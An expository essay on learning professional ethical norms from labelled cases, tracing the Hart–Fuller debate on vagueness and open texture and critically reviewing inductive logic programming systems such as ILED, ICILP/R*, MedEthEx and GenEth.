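# Can vague professional rules be learned from labelled cases?

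## What makes professional rules hard to state and to learn

Professional codes of ethics, like statutes, depend on general words such as "honest", "good faith" or "the public good". These words are usually easy to apply in ordinary cases. In unusual cases, competent people disagree about whether the word fits, or agree that it fits and still think the case should be an exception to the rule. Nobody has listed all such cases in advance.

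Some computer scientists start with cases that human judges have already decided and have a program search for a rule that accounts for the verdicts. The chief method, inductive logic programming, is a branch of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules a person can read and dispute. How well this works depends on what kind of thing a professional norm is. Much of the useful thinking on that question goes back to a 1950s debate among legal philosophers about an imaginary rule for a public park.

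### The rule against vehicles

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), first given as a lecture at Harvard, the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart considered a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into the park. The rule plainly excludes automobiles, but it is less clear whether it excludes bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart held that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate rules, and that around this core lies a penumbra of debatable cases. He was arguing against the American legal realists, who stressed how little legal rules determine what courts decide. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart thought the realists had concentrated too much on difficult appeals and overlooked the everyday cases in which a rule simply works. Schauer gives the example of a pickup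 truck driver, with family and picnic aboard, who reads the sign and turns around.

Three years later, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart explained why drafters cannot eliminate the penumbra. People cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not fully decided what they want. His example is an electric toy car. The people who banned vehicles had decided that quiet in the park was worth excluding cars, buses and motorcycles, but not whether it was worth disappointing children, because the question had not come up. Whoever settles that question makes a choice, which also fixes part of what "vehicle" means in this rule. Guidelines for interpretation reduce the uncertainty but do not remove it, because they also use general words that need interpreting.

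If Hart is right, no algorithm can learn from earlier verdicts how a rule applies to some new cases, such as the toy car, because there is no correct answer until someone decides the case.

### Vagueness, open texture and defeasibility

Hart's penumbra covers several different difficulties, which call for different remedies.

A term is vague when there is no sharp boundary to where it applies. The drafters of a rule that drivers must have their lights on after dark know that people will argue about dusk, but not about noon or midnight. Schauer suggests that some terms, such as the "best interests" of a child in a custody dispute or a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed, may have no clear instances at all if one goes by the words alone. Hart thought that even for a standard as loose as a "fair rate" for a public service, one can always name a price so high or so low that it would defeat any purpose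 the standard could have. This disagreement matters because professional codes are full of such standards, and a learner can start from agreed extremes if there are any.

A term has open texture if, however well defined it is so far, a new kind of case could arise for which its use is not settled. The Vienna Circle philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the idea in a 1945 paper, *Verifiability*, and Thornton (2023) reconstructs his argument in *Closing In on Open Texture*. Waismann was arguing against the doctrine that a statement has meaning only if one can verify it. Suppose somebody says that there is a cat next door, and the creature looks, feels and purrs like a cat. Then it grows to a gigantic size. Although "cat" had not been vague before, nothing in the earlier use of the word decides whether this is a cat with extraordinary powers or something else that had looked like a cat.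 Waismann conceded that cats do not do this, but he argued that because one might, no definition of an empirical term can rule out all doubt. He exempted mathematical terms, such as "triangle". Shapiro and Roberts (2019) restate the idea for predicates, the named properties and relations from which logical rules are built. On their account, a predicate has open texture if there could be an object whose status under it is left undecided.

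A defeasible rule holds by default but gives way to exceptions, which need not all be known in advance. *No ambulances in the park?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, takes an example from the legal scholar Richard Fallon in which somebody has a heart attack in a park and an ambulance arrives at the gate. An ambulance is clearly a vehicle, but it is doubtful whether a rule against vehicles in the park keeps it out. Hart's example is a promise to visit a friend, which a person may break to look after someone dangerously ill. The exception does not show that there was never a rule about promises, because "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule."

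Lawyers often confuse vagueness with open texture. Schauer partly blames Hart, who once wrote of "vagueness or 'open texture'" as if the two might be the same. Thornton argues that Hart was describing ordinary vagueness in law, and cites the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott's view that jurisprudence does not need the distinction, because the law has so much actual vagueness that no one need worry about possible vagueness.

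The distinction matters, though, for learning rules from cases. A designer who worries about dusk can collect more cases from dusk and see where the judges draw the line, or how widely they differ, but can't collect cases of a kind that nobody has met. The ambulance requires a further condition in the rule, while the word "vehicle" should keep its meaning. A program that concluded from the ambulance's admission that ambulances are not vehicles would apply the park rule correctly but misapply every other rule that mentions vehicles.

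### Purpose, and rules that miss it

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), his reply to Hart, Lon Fuller denied that words settle even the core cases. He asked whether a Second World War truck in perfect working order, which local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in a park that bans vehicles, is a core case or a penumbral one. Fuller thought that easy cases feel easy because the reader has already supplied the rule's purpose without noticing. A noisy automobile has to stay out whether the rule protects quiet or the safety of people walking, so nobody stops to ask which purpose it serves.

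Schauer finds Fuller's example better than the theory behind it. The truck memorial is puzzling only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had asked to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. The rule's words therefore carry some meaning before anyone consults its purpose, and Fuller had found a conflict between that meaning and the purpose.

By Schauer's account, Hart conceded in 1983 that a legal system may use purpose or intention to draw the line between core and penumbra, which could well let the truck in. He still did not accept that a system must do so to count as law. Readers still disagree about this. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, began Schauer's essay convinced that Hart was correct and finished it agreeing with Fuller.

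Fuller's other example shows how a rule can miss its purpose in both directions. A statute imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station, and the police bring in two men. One is a passenger who had fallen asleep sitting upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the officer arrested him before he fell asleep. Read literally, the statute applies to the passenger and not to the other man, although its evident aim was to stop people from lodging in the station. Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive when it covers cases outside its purpose, and under-inclusive when it misses cases within its purpose. In an earlier book, *Playing by the Rules* (1991), which Thornton quotes, Schauer adds that a rule with neither fault today may develop one later as new cases arise.

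Officials differ in what they do when a rule fits a case badly. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. Judges on both sides of the case agreed that the statute, read literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused it to him. In 1985, however, the United States Supreme Court enforced a filing deadline of "prior to December 31" literally, despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant to include the 31st. Schauer, who cites both cases, thinks the second approach can be reasonable, because a legal system may accept some bad results to keep every judge or police officer from rewriting rules according to what they think best. For this reason he rejects Hart's suggestion that all rules are necessarily open to new exceptions.

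A disciplinary committee that applies its code to the letter and one that applies it in spirit will give different verdicts on the same facts, which makes the code much harder to learn from cases. A program trained on either committee's verdicts has to learn how that committee treats exceptions as well as what the code's words mean. If it is trained on a mixture of the two, it may learn neither committee's approach.

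### Two clauses from professional codes

Vagueness, open texture and defeasibility usually occur together. *Scenarios and Recommendations for Ethical Interpretive AI* (Licato, Marji and Abraham, 2019) collects clauses from many professional codes, and two of those clauses illustrate this.

The software engineering code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, two associations of computing professionals, requires engineers to moderate their own interests, and those of employers, clients and users, "with the public good". Both "moderate" and "public good" are vague, since an engineer can serve the public to different degrees, and sacrifice more or less of the client's interests to do so. The term "software engineer" has open texture. It seemed clear when the code appeared in the 1990s, but it is now unclear whether it covers a person who only approves a program that an automated assistant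 wrote almost entirely. A fair working rule under this clause would be that an engineer warns the public of a dangerous security hole even when the client prefers silence. This rule is defeasible, because most engineers would make an exception if the repair were a day away and an early warning would only help attackers, and they could do so without redefining "client" or "warning".

An architects' code requires members who make public statements on architectural issues to disclose any payment for the statement and any economic interest in the issue. This clause is much more specific, but it raises the same difficulties. A lecture to a full hall is public and a remark to one's spouse is not, but a talk to twelve neighbours could count as either. If a firm sets up a chat program that answers strangers' questions in the style of its founder, it is unclear whether the founder is making the statements.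 The wording clearly covers an architect on a paid inspection who shouts to the people below that a balcony is about to fall, but no sensible committee would fault her for not disclosing her fee.

### Labelled cases and four tests

A labelled case is a description of a situation and the verdict that a judge, an ethicist or a trainer gave on it. For the architects' clause, a case might describe an architect who praises a new stadium on television without mentioning that the developer is paying her to do so, with the verdict "violation". The learner has to find the rule from a set of such cases.

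Rules are hard to learn from examples because the learner has to work out which details matter. In Hart's illustration, a father could tell his son the rule that every man must take off his hat in church. If he instead takes off his own hat and says "this is the right way to behave", the boy has to work out whether he must use his left hand or put the hat under the seat. The boy copes because he already knows a good deal about churches and about what adults think important. A program has only the knowledge that somebody has supplied, and any finite set of cases fits many different rules.

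Labelled cases from courts or disciplinary bodies are also an unrepresentative sample, because they leave out people who simply followed the rule, such as a driver who saw that vehicles were banned from a park and turned around at the gate. Karl Llewellyn, a leading legal realist, compared the relation of litigated cases to ordinary disputes with that of "homicidal mania or sleeping sickness" to normal life, in a passage that Schauer quotes. A learner trained on such cases sees many borderline cases (the rule's penumbra) and few clear ones (its core).

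Researchers can instead collect invented cases and ask people to judge them, as Licato and colleagues did. They took 76 phrases from professional codes and paid online workers with graduate degrees to invent situations that were clear instances of a phrase, clear non-instances, or borderline. Other workers then rated each situation from 1 ("very clear non-example") to 5 ("very clear example") and gave a reason. This produced 636 situations and 2,425 ratings. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.296, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. This figure is a poor guide to how often professionals disagree in practice, because the researchers had asked for borderline cases and the raters were probably not trained in the professions concerned. But it shows that a single label per case can hide a lot of disagreement.

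With cases and verdicts in hand, there are four tests of whether a learned rule captures the norm behind them.

The easiest test of a learned rule is whether it reproduces the verdicts in the cases the program learned it from. A failure needs to be explained, for example by a mislabelled case. Passing proves very little, because a list of the old cases and their verdicts would also pass.

Prediction requires correct verdicts on cases the program has not seen. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of lecture notes, gives an example of a rule that reproduces past verdicts but fails at prediction. Suppose every past case about vehicles in the park concerned things that are used on land, have four wheels and can carry a person. Judges who defined a vehicle by these features would agree with every earlier decision, but they would then ban wheelchairs and let helicopters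 land. The value of a good prediction score depends on where the new cases come from, because cases that closely resemble the old ones will not include the wheelchair.

A rule can also predict well for the wrong reasons. Suppose that every offender in the record drove something with a number plate. The rule "No number plates in the park" would then give correct verdicts until someone drove in without one. The test of right reasons therefore compares the conditions in the learned rule with the rationale, meaning the conditions that justify the verdict rather than merely accompany it. Hart similarly distinguished an adult who makes a legal chess move from a baby who happens to push the piece to the right square. One difference is that the adult, if challenged, would justify the move by the rule. An explicit logical rule lets an outsider see which conditions the program used. To judge whether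 they are the right ones, the outsider also needs an independent account of the rationale, which a verdict alone does not supply.

The last test is whether the learner recognises unsettled cases. If nobody has yet ruled on the toy car, a confident "forbidden" is a mistake even if the park authority later decides the same way, because the learner has made the authority's choice by default. Hart wrote that freezing a word's meaning settles issues in advance, "but also in the dark". A learner passes this test if it marks such cases and leaves them to a person.

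The test is hard to run because someone must first establish which cases are unsettled. Disagreement among judges is the obvious sign, but an unreliable one. For example, some of the early raters whom Licato and colleagues recruited took "very clear example" to mean that the description was easy to understand, so they gave top marks to situations that everyone else had rated lowest.

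## How inductive logic programming turns cases into rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) works on logical statements rather than prose, so somebody first has to translate each case. The case of the architect who praised a stadium on television while the developer was paying her could become three facts about her statement, s1: public(s1), paid(s1) and undisclosed(s1). The committee's verdict becomes violation(s1). Given enough facts and verdicts, the program searches for general rules that connect the facts to the verdicts.

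### Clauses and the learning task

ILP rules are clauses. A clause has a head, which is its conclusion, and a body, which is a list of conditions. If all the conditions hold, so does the conclusion. A suitable clause for the architects' code would be:

violation(X) ← public(X), paid(X), undisclosed(X)

The arrow means "if" and the commas mean "and". X is a variable that stands for any statement, so the clause also applies to statements no committee has considered yet. Several clauses can share a head, and each then describes a separate way of breaking the code.

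Katzouris, Artikis and Paliouras (2014), in *Incremental Learning of Event Definitions with Inductive Logic Programming*, define a learning task by three inputs. The background knowledge B consists of the facts and rules that the program has at the start. The examples E are either positive, meaning that the learned rules must yield them, or negative, meaning that they must not. For a code of ethics, the positive examples are usually violations and the negative ones acceptable conduct. The language bias M is the set of clauses that the program may use. The program then searches for a hypothesis H, a set of clauses from M, that meets two requirements:

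B ∪ H ⊨ e for every positive example e

B ∪ H ⊭ e for every negative example e

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". Every positive example must follow logically from the background knowledge together with the hypothesis, and no negative example may.

Designers often set M through mode declarations, which are templates that list which predicates may appear in the head of a clause, which may appear in its body, and where a clause takes a variable or a fixed value. Without such limits the hypothesis space would be too large to search. But the templates also restrict which features a rule can use. If "public" is not on the list, the program will never produce a rule that separates a lecture from a remark to one's spouse, even if the cases support one.

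### Making rules broader and narrower

A clause becomes more general when it loses a condition and more specific when it gains one. Without "undisclosed", the clause above would make every paid public statement a violation, including those by architects who disclosed the fee. ILP systems compare clauses using a test called θ-subsumption. Clause C is at least as general as clause D if one can replace the variables in C so that its head matches D's and every condition of C is also a condition of D.

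A hypothesis that misses a positive example is incomplete, and the program can repair it by dropping a condition or adding a clause. A hypothesis that covers a negative example is inconsistent, and the program can repair it by adding a condition or dropping a clause. These repairs are less predictable if the rules treat a statement as false when nothing on record proves it (negation as failure), because narrowing one clause can then lead to more conclusions overall.

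An ILP system called XHAIL starts its search by building the most specific clause it can for each positive example. Each clause includes every condition that holds in the example and that the mode declarations allow. Together these clauses form the kernel set. XHAIL replaces the names in them with variables, then deletes conditions and clauses, looking for the hypothesis with the fewest conditions that still accounts for all the examples.

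Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, work through an example from customer service. An employee tells a customer that a product is environmentally friendly, which has no bearing on the customer's question. The trainer marks this as unethical because it uses an irrelevant but emotive slogan to make a sale. The program receives three answers of this kind and two acceptable ones, which contain no slogan and are relevant. All three kernel clauses come out the same once variables replace the names:

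unethical(V) ← sensitiveSlogan(V), not relevant(V)

The published hypothesis keeps both conditions, although either one alone would separate the three bad answers from the two good ones. The hypothesis is therefore not minimal, though Dyoub and colleagues describe it that way. A search for the fewest conditions should have stopped at one, and the five cases don't determine which one. To justify both, the trainer would have to add two acceptable answers, one with a relevant slogan and one that is irrelevant but contains no slogan.

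### Learning as new cases arrive

XHAIL needs all its examples at once and starts from scratch when somebody adds more. It also slows down quickly as the task grows. The final search took 0.055 seconds in the slogan example, but 8.809 seconds after Dyoub and colleagues added cases about confidentiality and about competitors, which gave the program three rules to find.

They therefore planned to move to an incremental system such as ILED, which Katzouris and colleagues had built on top of XHAIL, originally to recognise activities such as fighting or meeting in annotated videos of a public space. ILED receives examples in batches called windows and keeps a running hypothesis. If a new window already fits, ILED leaves the hypothesis unchanged. Otherwise it builds a kernel set from the window and revises the hypothesis by adding a clause or adding conditions to an existing one. It then checks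 any new clause against the earlier windows, in at most one pass through them.

ILED can narrow a clause without losing old cases because each clause in the hypothesis has a support set, made up of the most specific kernel clauses that the clause subsumes. The support set is a compressed record of the kinds of cases the clause has to cover. When a clause is too broad, ILED narrows it by adding conditions from its support set. If the set holds two quite different kernel clauses, ILED may have to replace the broad clause with two narrower ones.

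ILED never deletes a clause or a condition, because searching back through old examples would take too much computation. On video and city transport data, Katzouris and colleagues found ILED much faster than XHAIL and no less accurate. The restriction is more of a problem for a code of ethics, because a clause that rests on a trainer's mistake stays in the hypothesis, and later cases can only narrow it.

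### The customer-service chatbot

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, used ILED to teach a chatbot which sales talk is unethical. The chatbot starts with very little ethical knowledge, such as a handwritten rule against giving customers incorrect information. A trainer types in invented requests and responses, with a verdict on each response, and the system turns the sentences into facts. The mode declarations allow three conditions in the body of a rule: no evidence supports the answer, it spreads a false belief, and it exploits emotions. Each clause also contains the condition answer(V), which only specifies V's type.

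In window one, the chatbot recommends a product as a healthy way to lose weight without giving evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. The shortest rule that fits this label is that every answer is unethical, and no case so far contradicts it. Window two contains an acceptable answer with supporting evidence. The rule wrongly classifies this answer as unethical, so ILED adds the missing condition from window one's kernel clause, and the rule then applies only to answers without evidence.

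In window three, the chatbot tells a customer that people become fat without the company's product. This answer is recorded as exploiting emotions and spreading a false belief, and it is labelled "unethical". The hypothesis stays the same. In window four, an acceptable answer exploits emotions but spreads no false belief, and the hypothesis gains a second clause, under which answers that spread a false belief are unethical. The hypothesis does not change in window five.

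| Window | Recorded about the answer | Trainer's verdict | Printed rules: an answer is unethical if… | Do the rules fit all cases so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no supporting evidence | unethical | it is an answer | yes |
| 2 | supporting evidence | acceptable | no evidence supports it | yes |
| 3 | exploits emotions, spreads a false belief | unethical | no evidence supports it | no, they miss window 3 |
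| 4 | exploits emotions, spreads no false belief | acceptable | no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief | yes |
| 5 | does neither | acceptable | no evidence supports it, or it spreads a false belief | yes |

The rule printed for window three does not cover the case in that window, because it requires a lack of evidence and the facts of the case do not mention evidence either way. By its own procedure, ILED should have added the clause about false beliefs here, one window earlier than it did. The support set is also wrong here, because it lists the kernel clause from window three under the old rule, which does not subsume that clause.

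The old rule would cover window three if the program treated unrecorded evidence as absent. But the facts in windows four and five don't mention evidence either, and the trainer accepted both answers. Because the clause about missing evidence stays in the hypothesis, the final rules would then wrongly reject two of the five answers.

A plausible explanation is that the cases got out of order. If window three had come straight after window one, the original rule that every answer is unethical would have covered both, and both kernel clauses would have belonged in its support set. ILED would then have had to split the rule in two at the next acceptable answer, much as it does in window four. The slip hardly affects the outcome, because the two final clauses fit all five cases if we read the facts literally. They also fit a sixth case, which repeats window three's features and verdict.

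Dyoub and colleagues wanted the chatbot to learn that it may appeal to customers' emotions but may not manipulate them through fear, rage or sadness. The finished rules do not capture this distinction, because the condition "exploits emotions" does not separate the two. In window four, the trainer accepted an answer with that feature. The rules therefore allow the chatbot to frighten customers as long as it has evidence and spreads no false belief.

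Dyoub and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it shows little more than that the method can run on such material. It uses only a handful of invented cases. The three permitted conditions allow only eight different clause bodies, and the rule sets built from them can produce only 20 different patterns of verdicts. The researchers held out no cases for testing the finished rules. The example therefore addresses only the easiest of the four tests for a learned rule, which is whether the rule reproduces the verdicts it was learned from.

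### A cleaner version

*Logic-based Machine Learning for Transparent Ethical Agents* (Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues, 2020) replaced the example with a simpler one, in which every printed rule fits its cases. Each answer has two features: whether it makes a health claim for the product and whether a verified certificate supports it. The answers in the first two windows make a claim without a certificate and are labelled unethical. ILED again begins with the rule that every answer is unethical. The third answer has a certificate, makes no claim and is acceptable, so ILED adds the condition that there is no certificate. The fourth has both a claim and a certificate, and the rule doesn't need to change. The last has neither and is acceptable, so ILED adds the condition that the answer makes a claim.

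The resulting rule, that an answer is unethical if it makes a claim without a verified certificate, is sensible. But two yes-or-no features can combine in only four ways, and the five windows include all four. The program describes cases only by these features, so any new case would match one it already has. A table of the four combinations and their verdicts would therefore work as well as the rule.

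Unlike such a table, the rule comes with a reason that a manager can check and dispute. When the system finds an answer unethical, it reports that the chatbot made the claim and that no verified certificate supports it. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) cites an experiment on whether people can use such rules. The participants could not find a relational concept in the data on their own, but they applied the definition correctly once an ILP system had produced it.

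### Does learning supply the missing rules?

These studies use learning because professional codes require honesty, accountability or fidelity but contain no intermediate rules for applying these principles to a particular conversation. Dyoub and colleagues hold that experts cannot write such rules for every possible situation, and that ILP can generate them from cases.

The learned rules are certainly of the right kind, since "Do not make a health claim without a certificate" is much easier to apply than "be honest". But Dyoub and colleagues knew that certificates matter before the program learned the rule. In their 2020 paper, they wrote the same rule by hand to illustrate their notation, a few paragraphs before they described the learning. In their 2019 study, they explained in prose that unsupported claims and false beliefs are unethical, then chose cases to teach this. Their experiments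 show that ILP can recover a rule that the researchers already know.

The designers also supplied the concepts that the rules use. In the 2020 version, ethical judges analyse each scenario to find the relevant facts. Someone then has to decide whether a particular sentence "spreads a false belief", which may be as hard as deciding whether it is honest. ILP only works out which combinations of the listed features lead to which verdict. With two or three features, a person could do this on paper. The program would be more useful with dozens of features and hundreds of cases, but none of these studies tested it at that scale.

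The learned rules also lack a link to the code itself. They conclude that an answer is "unethical" without mentioning words such as "honesty" or "confidentiality", so the program cannot show an employee which duty a bad answer violates. Trainers could easily fix this by labelling each case with the duty as well as the verdict. The Andersons' MedEthEx and GenEth, two earlier systems that used ILP on ethical dilemmas, describe their cases in terms of duties.

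In the XHAIL study, the competitor case comes closest to producing a rule that a reader of the code might not expect. An employee truthfully tells a customer that a cheaper rival uses substandard materials. The trainer marks this as unethical because it is unprofessional, although the code also demands honesty. From this case the program learned that it is unethical to give bad information about a competitor. The rule fills a gap between two general duties, but it is too broad. It would forbid an employee from warning a customer that the rival's product had caused injuries, and the program will not learn that exception until a trainer supplies a case of it.

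In slides on monitoring customer-service chats, Dyoub, Costantini and colleagues (2021) sensibly proposed that programmers encode the clear parts of a code of ethics by hand and that the system learn a new rule only when it has none for the case at hand. This requires the system to detect that it has no rule. The 2020 version could not, because it counted an answer as ethical whenever it could not show that the answer was unethical. It would therefore count a new kind of misconduct as ethical, just as it would an answer that a trainer had approved, and the learning step would never begin.

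### When trainers disagree

ILED also works only if the verdicts are consistent. If two trainers give opposite verdicts on cases with the same recorded facts, no set of clauses can fit both, and the revision fails. Wang, Li and Bao (2024), in *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, modified ILED to handle such conflicts. Their system, ICILP/R*, detects a conflict when two rules with different conclusions derive from most specific clauses with the same conditions. It scores each side by the number of examples it covers minus the number that contradict it, then keeps the side with the higher score and discards the other, together with the examples behind it.

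Wang and colleagues demonstrated the system on a chatbot for teenagers' mental health, using a single message in which a teenager writes of being very sad and wanting to die. The training data includes advice to restrain the user and deliberately malicious advice to encourage the user. The system turns the message into two facts, that the user is sad and that the user wants to die, and learns the rule to restrain a user who wants to die. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the rule agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction.

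Asimov's law plays no part in the learning, however. The score only counts labels, so if most of the advice had been malicious, the system would have kept the rule of encouraging the user. Taking the majority view is reasonable when the minority are careless or hostile, but less so when careful judges disagree because the term is unsettled or the recorded facts omit something one of them noticed. The system would then discard the dissenting verdicts and answer confidently when it should refer the case to a person.

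The study's other experiments measure how well the system learns from inconsistent data, but none of that data concerns ethics. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of a program's detections that are correct with the share of real instances it finds. A perfect score is 1. On five tasks that involve grouping the words of a sentence into phrases, ICILP/R* averaged 0.748, against 0.733 for an earlier system, INSPIRE, which did better on one of the five. On detecting when people in the videos meet, ICILP/R* scored 0.85, behind one other system, FastLAS, and ahead of two, ILASP3 and OLED. That ranking is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues took the rivals' scores from earlier publications and left out their own results on test sets whose labels they judged impossible.

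They also changed some of the labels in 1,000 of the video examples. ICILP/R* did much better than the simpler methods of skipping any window that contains a conflict or stopping learning after a set number of conflicts. But its score on unseen examples fell from 0.933 with 0.1 per cent of the labels changed (about one label) to 0.732 with 0.2 per cent (about two) and 0.664 with 1 per cent (about ten). So steep a fall suggests either that the score depends on a few rare events or that the learner is unstable. Verdicts on professional conduct are likely to conflict far more often, given how little the raters Licato and colleagues recruited agreed.

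## Learning how to weigh conflicting duties

The employee who truthfully tells a customer about a rival's poor materials is being honest but unprofessional. The chatbot programs learned a verdict on that case without recording that two duties were in conflict. In the early 2000s, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, had already begun work on programs meant to learn which duty should prevail, using data that included the duties in each case.

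### From duties to numbers

Their first program, Jeremy, did no learning. It applied Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, which says the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure for everyone affected. The user estimated how pleasant each action would be for each person (from 2 to −2) and how likely that was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results for each action. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) acknowledges that most ethicists reject the theory, because it can permit killing one person to save five.

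Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the British philosopher W.D. Ross, who held that people have several prima facie duties. A prima facie duty is an obligation that one should try to satisfy unless a stronger duty overrides it, so it works like a defeasible rule. Ross listed seven: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, justice, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and self-improvement. He left conflicts between them to intuition. Anderson and colleagues objected that people could then justify doing whatever they liked by calling the convenient duty the strongest. They wanted a decision procedure, and proposed to learn one from cases on which ethicists agree, then test it on further cases and revise it. John Rawls had recommended moving between principles and particular judgements in this way, which he called "reflective equilibrium".

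Their program MedEthEx advises on one type of medical dilemma. A competent adult patient has refused a treatment that a health worker recommends, and the worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties bear on the choice: nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for the patient's autonomy.

Each action gets an integer score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented. Autonomy has only three values in this dilemma: −1 for trying again, +1 for accepting a refusal that seems less than fully autonomous, and +2 for accepting a fully autonomous one.

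In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of a long-standing religious belief, although it would almost certainly cure an infection likely to kill him. Trying again to persuade him would serve his health, so it scores +2 on nonmaleficence and +2 on beneficence, but −1 on autonomy. Accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2 on the same duties. The ethicist judges that accepting is right, because the patient's decision is fully autonomous and concerns his own body. MedEthEx subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which leaves (−4, −4, +3). Positive numbers mark duties that favour the right action, and negative numbers mark duties that favour the other action.

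The program learned from this case and three others. The scores are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Try again | Accept | Verdict | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | accept | 0, −2, +2 |
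| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because he denies having cancer | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| Safe surgery on a large facial growth, apparently out of depression | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | try again | 0, +4, −2 |

### The learned principle

The rule to be learned defines a relation, supersedes(X, Y), which is true when action X is ethically preferable to action Y. Each case supplies a positive example and, with the two actions swapped, a negative one. Each clause sets lower bounds on the differences (written Δ), and the ILP program constrains as few duties as it can. It found four clauses:

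supersedes(X, Y) ← Δautonomy ≥ 3

supersedes(X, Y) ← Δnonmaleficence ≥ −1, Δbeneficence ≥ −3, Δautonomy ≥ −1

supersedes(X, Y) ← Δnonmaleficence ≥ 1, Δautonomy ≥ −2

supersedes(X, Y) ← Δbeneficence ≥ 3, Δautonomy ≥ −2

The published clauses also contain bounds of −4, which exclude nothing because no difference can be lower. In the antibiotic case, accepting has an autonomy difference of 3, so the first clause applies. Trying again satisfies no clause, because its autonomy difference is −3.

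Under this rule, the health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues call this philosophically interesting because it supports Ross's view that avoiding harm matters more than doing good.

### Why four cases were enough

They also report that four training cases sufficed for a dilemma with 18 possible cases. There are only 18 because the two actions mirror each other. The harm at stake can be none, some or severe, the benefit can be none, some or large, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which gives 3 × 3 × 2 combinations.

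Of the 14 combinations outside the training set, 12 need no learning because they follow from the four verdicts. If the worker should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will kill the patient, the worker should also accept one when less is at stake, so the antibiotic case settles all nine combinations with a fully autonomous refusal. In the same way, the virus case settles the combination in which the treatment would do no good, and the chemotherapy case settles three in which more is at stake.

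In the other two, the refusal is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent harm (some or severe) without improving the patient's quality of life. The learned principle recommends trying again in both. Its support for Ross depends on these combinations. The virus case shows that a small benefit does not justify another attempt, but no training case pairs a small harm with no benefit. A rule that treats the two duties alike would fit all four cases equally well: challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if the differences for harm and benefit add up to at least 4. MedEthEx arrived at the unequal rule because its search is biased towards clauses that constrain few duties. An ethicist may well agree that even a small harm justifies a second conversation, but the support for Ross would then come from that further judgement rather than from the four training cases.

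The principle is less reliable outside the 18 combinations. Anderson and colleagues planned to try it on other dilemmas with the same three duties. Suppose two treatments respect the patient's wishes equally, but the first is better by 4 on nonmaleficence and the second is better by 4 on beneficence. The first treatment supersedes the second under the third clause, but the second supersedes the first under the fourth. Each action supersedes the other in 151 of the 729 combinations of differences that the scale allows. These contradictions violate consistency, the first quality that Anderson and colleagues require of an ethical theory.

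### GenEth's dialogue with an ethicist

MedEthEx started with fixed duties and scales, while its successor, GenEth, builds them up as an ethicist enters cases. Anderson and Anderson's *GENETH* describes one such dialogue about a system that reminds patients to take their medicine. When a patient refuses, the system can notify an overseer or do nothing.

In the ethicist's first case, the patient will be harmed without the dose, and the right action is to notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm, prompts the ethicist to confirm it, and gives it a scale from −1 to +1. It then requests a case in which notifying would be wrong.

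The ethicist describes a patient whom the medicine would make only a little more comfortable, and names "benefit" as the relevant feature. The right action is to leave the patient alone, which lacks that feature, so GenEth proposes a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects this, and the duty becomes one to maximise benefit. Leaving the patient alone then does no better than the alternative on any recorded duty, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a reason in its favour. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

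In the third case, the medicine would remove debilitating symptoms, and the right action is to notify. This case has the same numbers as the second but the opposite verdict, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist can change a verdict, add a feature that separates the cases, or widen a scale, and chooses to widen the benefit scale to run from −2 to +2. The rules now give the same answers as MedEthEx's principle, and Anderson and Anderson count this agreement as a first validation. A fourth case, in which the patient does not respond at all, produces another contradiction, which the ethicist resolves by adding a duty to maximise interaction.

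This handles conflicting verdicts better than ICILP/R*, which discards one side. The silent patient is also a new kind of case, which GenEth can cover by extending its vocabulary once a person has noticed the difference. But an ethicist can separate any two cases by adding a feature, and the procedure has no test for whether that feature marks a real difference or is just an excuse.

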